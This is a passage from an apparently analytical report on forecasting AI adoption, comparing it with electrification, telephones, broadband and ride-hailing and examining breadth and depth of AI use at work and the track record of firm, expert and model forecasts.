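| 1930 | 10.4% | 84.8% | 74.4 |
| 1935 | 12.6% | 83.9% | 71.3 |
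| 1940 | 32.6% | 90.8% | 58.2 |
| 1950 | 77.7% | 96.6% | 18.9 |
| 1956 | 95.9% | 99.2% | 3.3 |

By 1956, 96% of farms had electricity. But a logistic curve fitted to the share of farms with electricity in 1925, 1930 and 1935 levels off at 13%, which would mean that about seven farms in eight would never have it.

Most farmers without electricity in 1935 lacked it because power companies would not build lines to them, not because they had refused it. A mile of rural line served only a few customers, so the companies did not build. That year the federal government created the Rural Electrification Administration, which made low-interest loans to farmers' cooperatives so they could build their own lines. The 13% was a real limit under the conditions of the time, and it disappeared when the government changed those conditions. A curve fitted to the farm data in 1935 could not have predicted this,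 because the change depended on a new law.

Farmers took up the telephone early, often by forming small companies and stringing the wires themselves. In 1920, 39% of American farms had a telephone, compared with 35% of all households. By 1930, the share had fallen to 34% of farms but risen to 41% of all households. Both shares fell during the Depression, to 25% of farms and 37% of all households in 1940.

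*Technology's Retreat* (1987), by the sociologist Claude Fischer, examines the decline in farm telephones. The sharp fall in farm incomes in the 1920s can't fully explain it, because the share of farms with a car rose from 31% to 58% in the same decade. Fischer also points to cheaply built lines that were wearing out, to rising charges, and to the car and the radio, which gave farmers other ways to visit neighbours and hear the news. Many of the farms without a telephone in 1940 had therefore once had one. Ownership recovered after the war, and in 1949 Congress extended the electrification loans to telephones. By 1959 about 65% of farms had one.

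In 1920, farms did not lag other households in telephone use, but farm use then fell, and by 1940 the gap was large. Neither slower adoption nor a lower final level describes this pattern, though someone who saw only the 1940 gap might have taken it for a permanent limit. Rural AI use could fall in the same way if the service got worse.

Home broadband has come closer to a lasting rural gap. In Pew's surveys, 31% of rural adults had it in 2007, compared with 49% of suburban adults. By 2021 most of the gap had closed, with 72% of rural adults and 79% of suburban adults connected. The 2023 figures were 73% and 86%, but Pew had changed how it interviewed people, so the gap may not really have widened. Rural areas are still between 7 and 13 points behind, more than twenty years after broadband reached American homes. Billions of dollars in subsidies have not closed the gap, partly because the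 last homes are the most expensive to connect.

Hybrid corn, electricity and telephones support the view that rural areas will catch up, but historians write about them partly because they eventually reached almost everyone. Ride-hailing apps such as Uber suggest that some rural gaps may last. In 2015, 21% of urban adults and 3% of rural adults had used one. By 2018, the figures were 45% and 19%. Rural use had grown much faster in proportion, as it would if rural areas were merely late, but the gap had widened from 18 to 26 points. Drivers in thinly populated counties spend too much time between passengers to make a living, so the final level of rural use will probably be lower unless the cars become driverless.

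A chatbot doesn't need other users nearby, so where the internet connection is good enough, low population density should limit AI much less than it limits ride-hailing. A lasting rural gap is more likely to come from work. If fewer rural jobs involve writing, analysis or programming, fewer people there will gain enough from AI to make adopting it worthwhile, however long they have had access. Use at work could then level off lower in rural areas than in cities while use at home catches up, so a forecaster with data on both should fit them separately before combining areas in one forecast.

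### The gap between rich and poor countries

Microsoft's country figures show a widening gap, in percentage points, between the Global North (the richer industrial countries) and the Global South (the poorer ones). The figures are based on the same kind of computer records as the county estimates.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
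| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The last row comes from the September update, as reported by IT之家. At this stage, either a delay or a lower ceiling would widen the gap, so the ratio is more informative. Use has grown by 26% in the North and 24% in the South since early 2025. If the South were only late, with the same 80% ceiling and the same speed as the North, its use would have grown proportionally faster than the North's and reached 17.2% by now. With a ceiling of 46%, which puts both regions at the same stage, it would have reached 16.5%. The actual figure of 16.2% is below both, which fits slower growth best, but a change in Microsoft's adjustments could explain the differences.

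Microsoft attributes the gap to electricity, internet connections and digital skills. Its report puts internet access at 90% of people in the North and 66% in the South. Dividing AI use by internet access implies that 31% of people online in the North and 23% in the South used AI in the first quarter of 2026. If as many people were online in the South as in the North, and the same fraction of them used AI, use there would be 21% instead of 15%. Internet access would then account for almost half of the gap. The calculation is partly circular, because Microsoft uses internet access to produce its estimates. But people without a connection can't use an online chatbot, so the South's ceiling is at most about two-thirds for now, and it will rise as more people connect.

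Countries can also catch up quickly once the tools suit them. South Korea's AI adoption rose from 30.7% in the second half of 2025 to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026, while the United States' rose from 28.3% to 33.0%. Microsoft credits much of the Korean growth to models that handle Korean far better than earlier ones did. Before those models, Korean users were in a similar position to Alabama's farmers before anyone had bred a hybrid for their climate. Speakers of languages that AI still handles badly may be in that position now.

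## Partial substitution: using AI for some of the work

Figures like Microsoft's count a person as a user whether they ask a chatbot one question a month or work with it all day, so they don't show how much of the work AI covers. The share of all work hours in which people use AI is breadth multiplied by depth:

$$W = b \times d$$

Here b is the share of workers who use AI, and d is the share of their hours in which they use it. If half of workers use AI for 8% of their hours, W is 4%. If the other half adopted it and used it just as much, W would be only 8%. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also forecasts W.

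The newest US estimate of W is 6.3%, for the second quarter of 2026, from the worker survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, as reported in The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* In the same quarter, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week. If users and non-users work the same number of hours, depth is 6.3/39.2, or 16%, which is about six and a half hours in a 40-hour week.

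Universal adoption at that depth would bring W to 16%. Even this is probably too high, because many of the remaining non-users have jobs with few tasks AI can do. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that 79% of software developers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 11% of housekeepers.

Breadth can grow at most 2.6-fold from its present level, while depth could in principle grow sixfold. Longer-range forecasts therefore depend more on depth.

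### Work that AI does alone, shares or leaves unchanged

An assisted hour could be one in which AI suggested a single sentence or one in which it drafted a whole report. To estimate how much human work AI replaces, a forecaster can divide each user's original work into three parts. AI does a share a alone, the person and AI do a share j together, and the person does the rest as before. The human time needed for the same output then falls by

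$$\Delta H = b\,[\,a(1-r) + js\,]$$

where r is the time a person spends instructing and checking AI on a task it does alone, as a fraction of the time the task used to take, and s is the fraction of time saved on a joint task.

Suppose that half of workers use AI, which does 5% of their work alone and shares another 15% with them. If r is 10% and s is 25%, each user saves 4.5% of their time on the tasks AI does alone and 3.75% on the shared tasks, or 8.25% in total. Across the workforce, the saving is 4.1% of work time, less than half of the 10% of work that involves AI.

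A value of 25% for s is close to what workers report. According to the FRED Blog, AI saves 2.2% of all work hours. Without AI, the assisted work would have taken 8.5% of hours instead of 6.3%, a saving of 26%. These figures are rough because they rely on workers' own estimates of how long a task would otherwise have taken.

In July 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI asked 1,106 employed Americans how much of ten common tasks AI does for them. The table shows the results for four of the tasks, as shares of the workers who perform each one (*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI*, 2026).

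| Task | AI does most or all | AI does part | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing computer systems or software | 10% | 47% | 43% |
| Analysing data | under 7% | at least 39% | 54% |
| Reading work documents | under 7% | at least 32% | 61% |
| Maintaining records | under 7% | at least 18% | 75% |

Workers reported saving time in 37% of cases when AI did part of a task and in 53% when it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, so s is negative for some tasks. Workers may be handing over the tasks AI does best first. If so, the 53% would fall as they handed over harder ones.

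One in five workers told Epoch AI that AI now handles at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. In these cases, the time saved is the coworker's or contractor's. A manager who stops sending data to a freelance analyst may spend more of their own time on the analysis, while the freelancer loses all of that work. A survey of the manager's hours would show only a little extra AI use.

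### Many users, few tasks

A person counts as a user if AI helps with even one task, so breadth can be high even when few people use AI for any one task. Suppose each worker has five tasks and a 25% chance of using AI for each. If the chances are independent, 76% of workers use AI for at least one task.

Real use follows a similar pattern. Bick and colleagues showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, then asked which ones they performed (4.7 on average) and which they regularly used AI for. In about 15% of occupations, more than 70% of workers used AI for something, but the highest rate of AI use for any single task was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Only about 3% of tasks had a rate above 50%.

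Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". They also show how it limits the effect on the economy. In their model, the percentage gain in output is

$$\sum_t \omega_t\, a_t\, g_t$$

where ω is a task's share of all work, a is the share of the workers doing the task who use AI for it (a different quantity from the a in the previous formula), and g is the productivity gain for those who do. A task that makes up 5% of work, with 40% of workers using AI and a 25% gain, adds 0.5% to output. If everyone used AI for that task, the gain would be 1.25%.

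Firms use AI narrowly too. The U.S. Census Bureau asked firms in its winter supplement about 15 business functions, such as finance, marketing and customer service. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer functions. The most common functions are sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). In 65% of firms whose workers use generative AI, those workers use it for three or fewer kinds of task. The most common task is writing or editing, at 85%.

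The number of functions is only a loose guide to depth, because functions differ in size. A restaurant might use AI for marketing, bookkeeping and hiring, which is three of 15 functions, or 20%, while most of its staff still cook and serve. A software company that uses AI in only one function, software development, could be using it for half of its work.

Among firms that report an effect on their workers' tasks, 66% say that AI assists people without replacing any task, according to TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs*. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number, according to a summary of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. About 2% of firms using AI reported that it had reduced employment. Reductions were more common among firms that used AI in more functions and had invested more in changing their operations, so the figure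 may be low because most firms currently use AI narrowly. However, the data cover only one point in time and cannot show that wider use caused the reductions.

### Hours of use

Senior executives may spend less time using AI than workers do on average. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two-thirds of executives used AI regularly, but average use was 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. The comparable figure for all American workers is about 2.5 hours, if the executive average includes those who don't use AI. Nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

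Among Americans who use generative AI at work or in their personal lives, nearly 90% use it every week but only about a quarter use it every day, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

Estimates of AI-assisted work hours are rough because workers report their use in broad ranges. According to the notes to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (2026), Bick, Blandin and Deming ask workers whether they used AI on one, several or all workdays in the previous week. Workers also report whether their daily use was under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. Someone who works 40 hours over five days and uses AI for one to four hours every day could have used it for anywhere from 5 to 20 hours. The published figure uses the midpoint, 12.5 hours, or 31% of the week.

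These wide ranges can hide growth in how long each person uses AI. Someone who goes from an hour and a half a day to three and a half stays in the same range, so their estimated hours do not change. In late 2024, 32% of users were already spending at least an hour per workday on AI and 47% were spending 15 to 59 minutes, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*.

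### Whether users are going deeper

Between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, W rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. Breadth rose from 28.2% to 39.2% over roughly the same period, so depth rose only from about 14.5% to 16%. About three-quarters of the growth in assisted hours came from new users. The comparison is approximate because the hours series seems to start a quarter later than the user series. Bick and colleagues describe average weekly hours among people who use AI at work as flat since November 2024.

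Individual users may be using AI for more of their work even when the average is flat, because new users tend to be lighter users and pull the average down. Suppose the 11% of workers who started using AI since 2024 use it for 8% of their hours. They would contribute 0.9 points of the 6.3% total, leaving 5.4 points from the original users. The original users' depth would have risen from 14.5% to 19%, while the average for all users rose only to 16%. Interviewing the same people over time would show whether this happened.

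Other measures of intensity show a different pace. In 2023, 11% of American employees told Gallup that they used AI at least a few times a week, as Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports. That was about half of the 21% who used it at all. By August 2026, 32% used it that often and 53% used it at all, so the share of users who were frequent users had risen modestly, to 60%.

The volume of text has grown much faster. In October 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was processing 50 times as many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) as it had in November 2023. The number of ChatGPT users had grown 2.5- to 3-fold in that time, so Epoch AI estimated that tokens per user had grown up to 20-fold. But longer answers use more tokens without doing more of anyone's work, and OpenAI's total includes text processed for other companies' software.

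Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports that by November 2025, ChatGPT users were spending 17 minutes a day in its app, up 6% since March, and Gemini users were spending 11 minutes, up about 120%. It concludes that people were probably using AI much more intensely than before, but describes the evidence as limited. Hours and tasks are better measures than tokens for forecasting work, and both have grown slowly.

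There is a good argument that depth will keep growing even if the tools stay the same. Bick and colleagues suggest that people make a one-time effort to learn to use AI for a task where the benefit is clear, then find it easy to apply to others. In their data, experienced users use AI for more tasks, and workers whose jobs include tasks where AI use is common are also more likely to use it for their other tasks. People with the most to gain probably started earliest, which weakens the first finding as evidence. The second is harder to explain that way, although workers in such jobs may simply be better with computers.

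### Search engines and chatbots side by side

Web search is the best-measured case of people using AI alongside an older technology for the same purpose. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) follows 45,386 American households from October 2024 to July 2025, using records of their desktop browsing.

Researchers first compared households that started using ChatGPT with households that started later. Weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly when a household adopted ChatGPT, then fell. After 20 to 30 weeks, they were down by about 39% of the pre-adoption average. The households chose when to adopt, so something else may have changed at the same time. For example, a student might start using ChatGPT in the middle of a big project and search less once the project ended.

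Over the same months, the share of active households using Google stayed near 49%, while ChatGPT's share rose from 4.6% to a peak of 7.9%. A forecaster who counted only Google's users would have seen no substitution. If 7.9% of households searched 39% less, and had previously searched as much as other households, total searches would fall by about 3%. The breadth-times-depth formula therefore applies to the decline of an old technology as well as the growth of a new one.

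The second comparison uses a change whose timing the households did not choose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Shi and colleagues compared people who had already been using ChatGPT without an account with people who had been using Google's Gemini. ChatGPT use rose after the change, but they detected no overall change in conventional searches.

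The effect differed between light and heavy searchers. Households that had searched less before the change cut their searches by 3.7 a week, or 36%. For heavier searchers, the estimate was positive but too imprecise to show a change, although their use of ChatGPT rose by a similar amount. Shi and colleagues suggest that the two groups were looking for different things. Light searchers more often ended up at software tools and brands' shops, and ChatGPT can answer some of the questions that lead people there. Heavy searchers more often went to social media and adult sites, which a chatbot's answer can't easily replace. Similarly, farmers kept their horses for jobs that early tractors could not do.

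These results depend on the comparison group. An earlier version of the paper, described in PPC Land's *Wider ChatGPT Search access cuts traditional search 9.4%, study finds*, combined three expansions of access and compared households that gained web search with households that had used neither ChatGPT nor Claude. It found that traditional search fell by 9.4% on average, and that the fall grew to 17% after twenty weeks. The newer comparison is more convincing, because people who already use one chatbot are more like ChatGPT users than people who use none. But it covers only the expansion to people without an account, who may be lighter users than those who sign in.

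Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, reached a conclusion more favourable to search engines. Using browsing data from 2019 to 2024, they found that people searched slightly more for a short time after adopting a chatbot and then visited a wider range of websites. They also recorded the browsing of 308 volunteers from May 2025. Among those who used chatbots, only about 8% of browsing sessions included one, and most of those sessions also included a search engine.

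The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Both found a brief rise in searches after adoption, and Shi and colleagues found the fall only later. Most of Gholami and colleagues' study period also came before ChatGPT could search the web. A forecaster would have concluded from the first few weeks that chatbots complement search, and from data half a year later that they replace part of it.

Neither dataset shows how the work will eventually be divided. Shi and colleagues' data cover only desktop computers and end in July 2025. The researchers note that in November 2026 OpenAI put ChatGPT's search volume at a fifth of Google's, counting only requests that trigger a web search. Substitution may have gone much further since their data ended, though some of those requests are probably searches nobody would have made on Google.

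### Countries that adopted a technology but used less of it

For older technologies, the long-run gap between countries has come increasingly from depth of use. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied 25 technologies, from spinning machines to the internet, in 139 countries over two centuries. They found that a technology's adoption curve has nearly the same shape everywhere, but it may be shifted to the right because the technology arrived later (the adoption lag), or downwards because the country uses less of it even after a long time (the intensity of use). Their measure of intensity adjusts for the size of each country's economy and for late arrival, so a country does not score low merely because it is poor or started late.

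They then compared Western countries (a group that includes Japan) with the rest of the world. The table shows what their fitted trends imply for technologies invented at the start and end of the period.

| Technology invented in | Lag, Western countries | Lag, other countries | Intensity in other countries, relative to Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

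The difference in arrival times shrank from about 42 years to three or four, while the difference in intensity grew. Individual technologies vary widely around the intensity trend, which explains only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West. The gap in intensity also widened under several other methods, by about 0.4% to 0.9% for each later year of invention. When Comin and Mestieri put both trends into a model of economic growth, differences in how technologies spread accounted for about 75% of the increase in the income gap between the two groups of countries from 1820 to 2000.

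If AI follows this pattern, poorer countries could catch up within a few years in the share of people using it, but still use it for a much smaller share of their work. Suppose that 80% of workers everywhere eventually use AI, for 20% of their hours in rich countries and 9.4% in the average country. The second figure is 47% of the first, which is the average intensity Comin and Mestieri found across all their technologies. W would then be 16% in rich countries and 7.5% in the average one. Microsoft's estimates would show no gap because they count users.

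The pattern may not hold for AI, because many of the 25 technologies were machines that each country had to buy and maintain, such as tractors, ships and steel furnaces, whereas a chatbot runs on a phone that people already own. But the internet and the mobile phone, which are closer to AI, also had an average intensity of just under half the Western level. Low wages are a reason to expect the same for AI, because they make an hour saved worth less, so a subscription sold at one world price pays for itself on fewer tasks.

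Comin and Mestieri did not try to explain why intensity diverged, so a forecaster can't check whether the causes apply to AI. Their results are also about countries, so applying them to rural areas or small firms is an analogy. It is plausible because both have less of the office work in which AI use is deepest.

### Agents and longer tasks

The argument that depth will grow slowly relies mostly on data about people typing questions into chatbots. Others argue that agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, will make that data irrelevant. A worker might save ten minutes by getting help with a paragraph but could save days by handing over a whole project. On this view, depth will grow much faster than breadth from now on, and the first signs should appear in software.

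Recent data from computing jobs fit this view. In FRED data, the share of work hours assisted by AI in computer and mathematical occupations was 9.2% in late 2024, 9.7% a year later and 15.1% in the second quarter of 2026. Most of the computing occupations in the study by Bick and colleagues already had adoption rates of around 80%, so breadth had little room to grow. If breadth stayed at 80%, depth rose from 12% to 19% of users' hours in the last six months of that period. Software design is also the task that workers most often told Epoch AI they hand over almost entirely.

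Six months is a short time, and the figures for single occupations are noisy because each quarterly survey includes at most a few hundred people from any one group. Assisted hours in science occupations rose from 3.2% to 12.7% between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then fell to 10.1%, according to FRED. In finance and insurance they reached 11.0%, then fell to 9.7%. The rise in computing could also partly reverse in the next survey.

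A larger problem is that assisted hours could fall as agents do more. The survey counts only the time people spend actively using AI, so it leaves out an agent that works for three hours while its user does something else. In the earlier example, AI did 5% of each user's work alone and shared 15%. Users spent 0.5% of their original hours on checking and 11.25% on joint tasks, so assisted hours were 5.9% across the workforce. Now suppose that agents do 15% alone and share 5%. Assisted hours fall to 2.6%, while the time saved per user rises from 8.25% to 14.75%. A forecaster relying on W would conclude that AI use had fallen by more than half, even though AI was replacing almost twice as much human time.

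To detect this kind of change, a forecaster has to track the share of tasks that AI does mostly alone and the human time spent on each finished piece of work. The 10% of software designers who hand over most or all of that task is a useful baseline. If a repeat of Epoch AI's survey next year found that the share had reached 30%, that would be strong evidence for the agents view, even if assisted hours had not risen. If the share stayed near 10%, the rise in computing hours would look more like the result of people working alongside AI for longer.

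The gain from handing tasks to AI also depends on how much checking the work needs. Workers told Epoch AI that they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. If checking took half as long as doing the task, agents that did 15% of a user's work on their own would save 7.5% of the user's time instead of 13.5%. Checking could take longer as tasks grow, because a mistake in a week's work is harder to find than one in a paragraph.

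Software agents cannot do some kinds of work, however capable they are at a computer. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, no worker reported using AI to drive a truck, collect specimens from patients or prepare a treatment room. Depth could therefore rise quickly for programmers and analysts while staying close to zero for many nurses and drivers, and a national average would describe neither group well.

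## How forecasts of AI adoption have done so far

Since September 2023, the U.S. Census Bureau has asked firms whether they currently use AI and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. The share answering yes to the second question is a forecast of AI use six months later. For most of these forecasts, the six months have now passed.

### Firms' forecasts for the next six months

Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels of the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis found in *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (2026) that AI use at first grew more slowly than firms expected, then faster for a short period, and lately at close to the expected rate. The Bureau's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that firms' expectations were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, but that accuracy varied greatly between industries.

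In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% over six months, but it grew by 14%, TechInformed reports. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

In the early years, a forecaster who assumed no change would also have had an average error of about 2 points. Under the old wording of the question, AI use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in September 2025, an average of 1.6 points every six months, so a six-month forecast of no change would have been off by 1.6 points on average. For the third quarter of 2023, growth of 25% would have taken use from 3.7% to 4.6%, but actual growth of 14% took it to 4.2%. Firms' forecasts were therefore off by at least 0.4 points, compared with 0.5 points for a forecast of no change.

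Since AI use among firms began to rise faster, it has clearly exceeded the no-change forecast. The table's starting figures for spring 2025 come from *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025), and those for January 2026 come from *The New AI Divide*, an analysis of the Census data by the office-rental company WeWork.

| Forecast made | Use at the time | Expected six months later | Actual | Firms' error | Error from assuming no change |
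|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 7% | 11% | 10% | 1 point too high | 3 points too low |
| January 2026 | 17.7% | 22.4% | 21.7% | 0.7 points too high | 4.0 points too low |

The change of wording in November 2025 does not affect either row, because the forecast and the outcome in each row are based on the same question. It is hard to see in the national figures for 2025 the period of faster-than-expected adoption that Highfill and Samuels describe. The spring forecast was slightly too high, and Allen finds that use in June was in line with what firms had expected in January.

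Firms' answers can also show a change of pace before it happens. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, points out that expected use began to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still on its old trend. Actual use sped up at the beginning of 2025. A curve fitted to past use could not have predicted the change.

The forecasts are much less reliable for smaller groups of firms. In January 2026, firms with 100 to 249 employees expected their use of AI to rise from about 28% to 39% by July, but it reached only 30.5%, according to WeWork. Firms that operate in several sectors expected a rise of 12.6 percentage points but saw 5.4. For both groups, a forecast of no change would have been more accurate. By contrast, firms in finance and in professional services underestimated how much their use would grow by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed.

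Chance probably explains part of these misses. Goldschlag puts the standard error of a sector's estimate at 1 to 3 points, so sampling error alone could shift the gap between a forecast and an outcome by as much as 8 points. WeWork concludes that businesses keep overestimating their own use, partly because 28 of 48 states fell short of their forecasts. But if overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, at least 28 states would still fall short about one time in six.

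Each firm answers yes, no or don't know when asked whether it will use AI within six months. The national forecast is the share that answer yes, so it is accurate only if the firms that say yes but don't use AI are roughly balanced by those that use it without having said yes. In winter 2025–26, 22% of firms answered "don't know". If a tenth of them had adopted AI while every other firm did as it expected, the forecast would have been 2.2 percentage points too low.

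The latest forecast already looks too low. In July 2026, firms expected AI use to rise by 2.8 points over six months, to 24.5% in January 2027, but it had reached 24.6% by early October. WeWork had taken the smaller expected increase as a sign that adoption was cooling.

### The expert panel's forecast of work hours

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The panel forecasts the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI. For each year, experts gave a median, which they thought the outcome was equally likely to fall above or below, and a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the outcome.

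| Year | Median expert | Middle half of experts' medians | Typical expert's own 50% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4% | 3–5% | 2.5–6% |
| 2027 | 8% | 5–15% | 5–14% |
| 2030 | 18% | 9–30% | 9–28% |

A tenth of the experts expected more than 40% in 2030. The median forecast from a sample of the public was 10%. Superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, gave figures similar to the experts'.

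The experts' forecasts differ from one another by about as much as the uncertainty each expert expressed, so anyone using the forecast should allow for a wider range than either column shows. Experts who gave low figures often argued that jobs such as bartending and plumbing do not need generative AI and that organisations change slowly. Those who gave high figures expected AI to spread through software people already use and through students who bring the habit of using it into their first jobs.

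The panel started from a figure that was too low. Its experts were shown a baseline of 2% for September 2024, from an early version of the worker survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming. The economists later revised their method, and the figure for late 2024 became 4.1%. The panel's forecast of 4% for 2025 was therefore slightly below the revised figure for a year earlier.

How much this matters for 2030 depends on how the experts reached their answers. If they scaled up from a starting figure, a ninefold increase from 2% gives 18%, but the same increase from 4.1% gives 37%. Experts who instead estimated how many hours of work AI could plausibly help with would have had less reason to change their answer.

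The newest estimate, 6.3% for the second quarter of 2026, is slightly above the panel's forecast path. If the share keeps rising by as many percentage points a year as it has since late 2024, it will reach 8.5% at the end of 2027 and 13% at the end of 2030. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year instead, it will reach 9.7% and 23%. The panel's forecast of 18% for 2030 is between the two results, and its forecast of 8% for 2027 is below both.

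The panel's question combines breadth (the share of workers who use AI) and depth (the share of their hours in which they use it). Depth is now about 16%. Reaching 18% overall would require a depth of 22.5% if 80% of workers used AI, or 30% if 60% did. The experts did not have to state a ceiling or estimate how many people would never use AI or would stop using it, so two experts could both answer 18% while disagreeing about all of these.

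The Forecasting Research Institute has since repeated some of its questions. In the panel's eighth survey, 53% of experts thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely match that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity, up from 38% of the same people in the first survey, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The increase suggests higher forecasts of AI-assisted work hours, but experts could also expect AI to matter more because it works without a person present, which would not count as assisted hours.

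### A path borrowed from earlier technologies

With so little history for generative AI, some forecasters use the history of other technologies instead. The best-known example is from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, built the adoption path in three steps:

1. He collected data on use at work for personal computers, the internet, cloud computing and smartphones, and counted the years from each one's first mass-market product, such as the IBM PC in 1981 and the iPhone in 2007.
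2. He combined the four curves into one common curve.
3. He extended that curve to 35 years after launch and started generative AI on it in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

After ten years, 40–50% of workers were using each of the four technologies. Adoption then continued, but much more slowly. Arnon therefore projects that firms will have almost fully adopted generative AI by about 2040, with small gains after that.

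"Fully" here refers to tasks and not to people. Arnon's ceiling is 100% of the tasks that are profitable to automate, a term he uses for both replacing workers and helping them. The share of GDP that AI affects in year t is

$$0.40 \times 0.23 \times a(t)$$

where 0.40 is the share of the economy exposed to AI, 0.23 is the share of exposed tasks worth automating, and a(t) is the position on the borrowed curve, which rises from 0 to 1. At the ceiling, AI affects about 9% of GDP. Arnon expects this to grow to about 15% over two decades as exposed industries expand and automating becomes profitable for more tasks. The other tasks are permanent holdouts in this model, but it has no category for people who refuse AI or stop using it.

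The borrowed curve measures the breadth of adoption, but Arnon uses it for a(t), which is closer to depth. For computers and the internet, the data count workers who use them; for cloud computing, employment in firms that use it; and for smartphones, industries in which at least 2% of job advertisements mention them. The method therefore works only if AI spreads across tasks as fast as the earlier technologies spread across workers and firms. All four technologies also succeeded, so the curve can't reflect the chance that AI use stalls.

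The 23% figure is even weaker because it comes from a 2024 study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, and in computer vision a firm typically has to pay for a system built for its own task. A chatbot subscription costs far less, so many more tasks could be worth automating.

So far, use has run ahead of this path. Generative AI reached 41% of workers in three years, while the earlier technologies took about ten years to reach that level. AI already assists 6.3% of work hours, about two-thirds of the model's current ceiling of 9%, although the model projects near-complete adoption only around 2040. The comparison is rough, because the 6.3% includes hours with only a little help from AI, while the 9% covers automated tasks and is a share of GDP. But it suggests that the path is too slow, the ceiling is too low, or both.

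### What executives expect over three years

Executives expect few firms to start using AI. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monitor, a net 4% of firms expect to do so within three years. Goldschlag found that firms in the Census survey expected about the same increase, 4 points, in only six months.

The two forecasts conflict less than they appear to. Executives report much higher current use because the executive surveys include more large firms and a broader list of technologies. If the forecast rise of 4 percentage points is added to the 69% of firms that already used AI in the four-country survey, use would reach 73% by about the end of 2028, leaving more than a quarter of firms without it. The rise is also net of firms that stop using AI, so it could mean that 4% start and none stop, or that 10% start and 6% stop.

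Executives expect more change in results than in the number of firms using AI. Yotzov and colleagues report that, on average, executives predict AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%, over the next three years. Employees expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Nobody can check these forecasts until late 2028, but most of the same executives saw no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

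Earlier expectations about the results of AI adoption have a mixed record. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons firms gave for adopting AI in 2016–2018 with what later happened in their industries. In industries where firms wanted to automate labour, labour's contribution to growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Productivity did grow faster in industries where firms wanted to expand their products. The data cover whole industries, so they can't show whether the firms that adopted AI got what they wanted.

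The table compares the four forecasts.

| Forecast | What it measures | Ceiling | Holdouts | Lapsed users | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms, six months ahead | Breadth, firms | None stated | Firms that answer no | Users can answer no | 0.7 points too high in July 2026 |
| Expert panel, to 2030 | Breadth and depth, as work hours | None stated | Left to each expert | Left to each expert | Slightly too low |
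| Arnon, to 2057 | Depth, as tasks | All profitable tasks, about 9% of GDP, rising to 15% | Unprofitable tasks, not people | None | Too slow, on rough comparisons |
| Executives, three years ahead | Breadth, firms | None stated; about 73% of firms by 2028 if added to present use | Firms that expect no use | Included only in the net figure | Due in late 2028 |

None of the four says where adoption will finally stop among people or firms. The argument about that level rests on other evidence.

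### The case for near-universal adoption

The best evidence that AI adoption will become nearly universal is how fast it is growing. Computer use at work rose from 24.6% of employed adults in 1984 to 49.8% in 1997, or about 2 points a year, according to Goldschlag. Allen reports that use of generative AI at work rose by 9.7 points in the year to November 2025. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in 2025, at work or outside it, 10 points more than a year earlier.

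AI has spread this quickly in large part because people already had the equipment. In the 1980s an office had to buy a computer for each worker, while a new user of ChatGPT needed only a browser. That makes it easy to start, but it is little evidence of how many people will eventually want to. Goldschlag notes that social media, which had the same advantage, went from 5% of American adults to over 40% between 2005 and 2010. Its growth then slowed, and in 2021 Pew found that about seven in ten adults used it.

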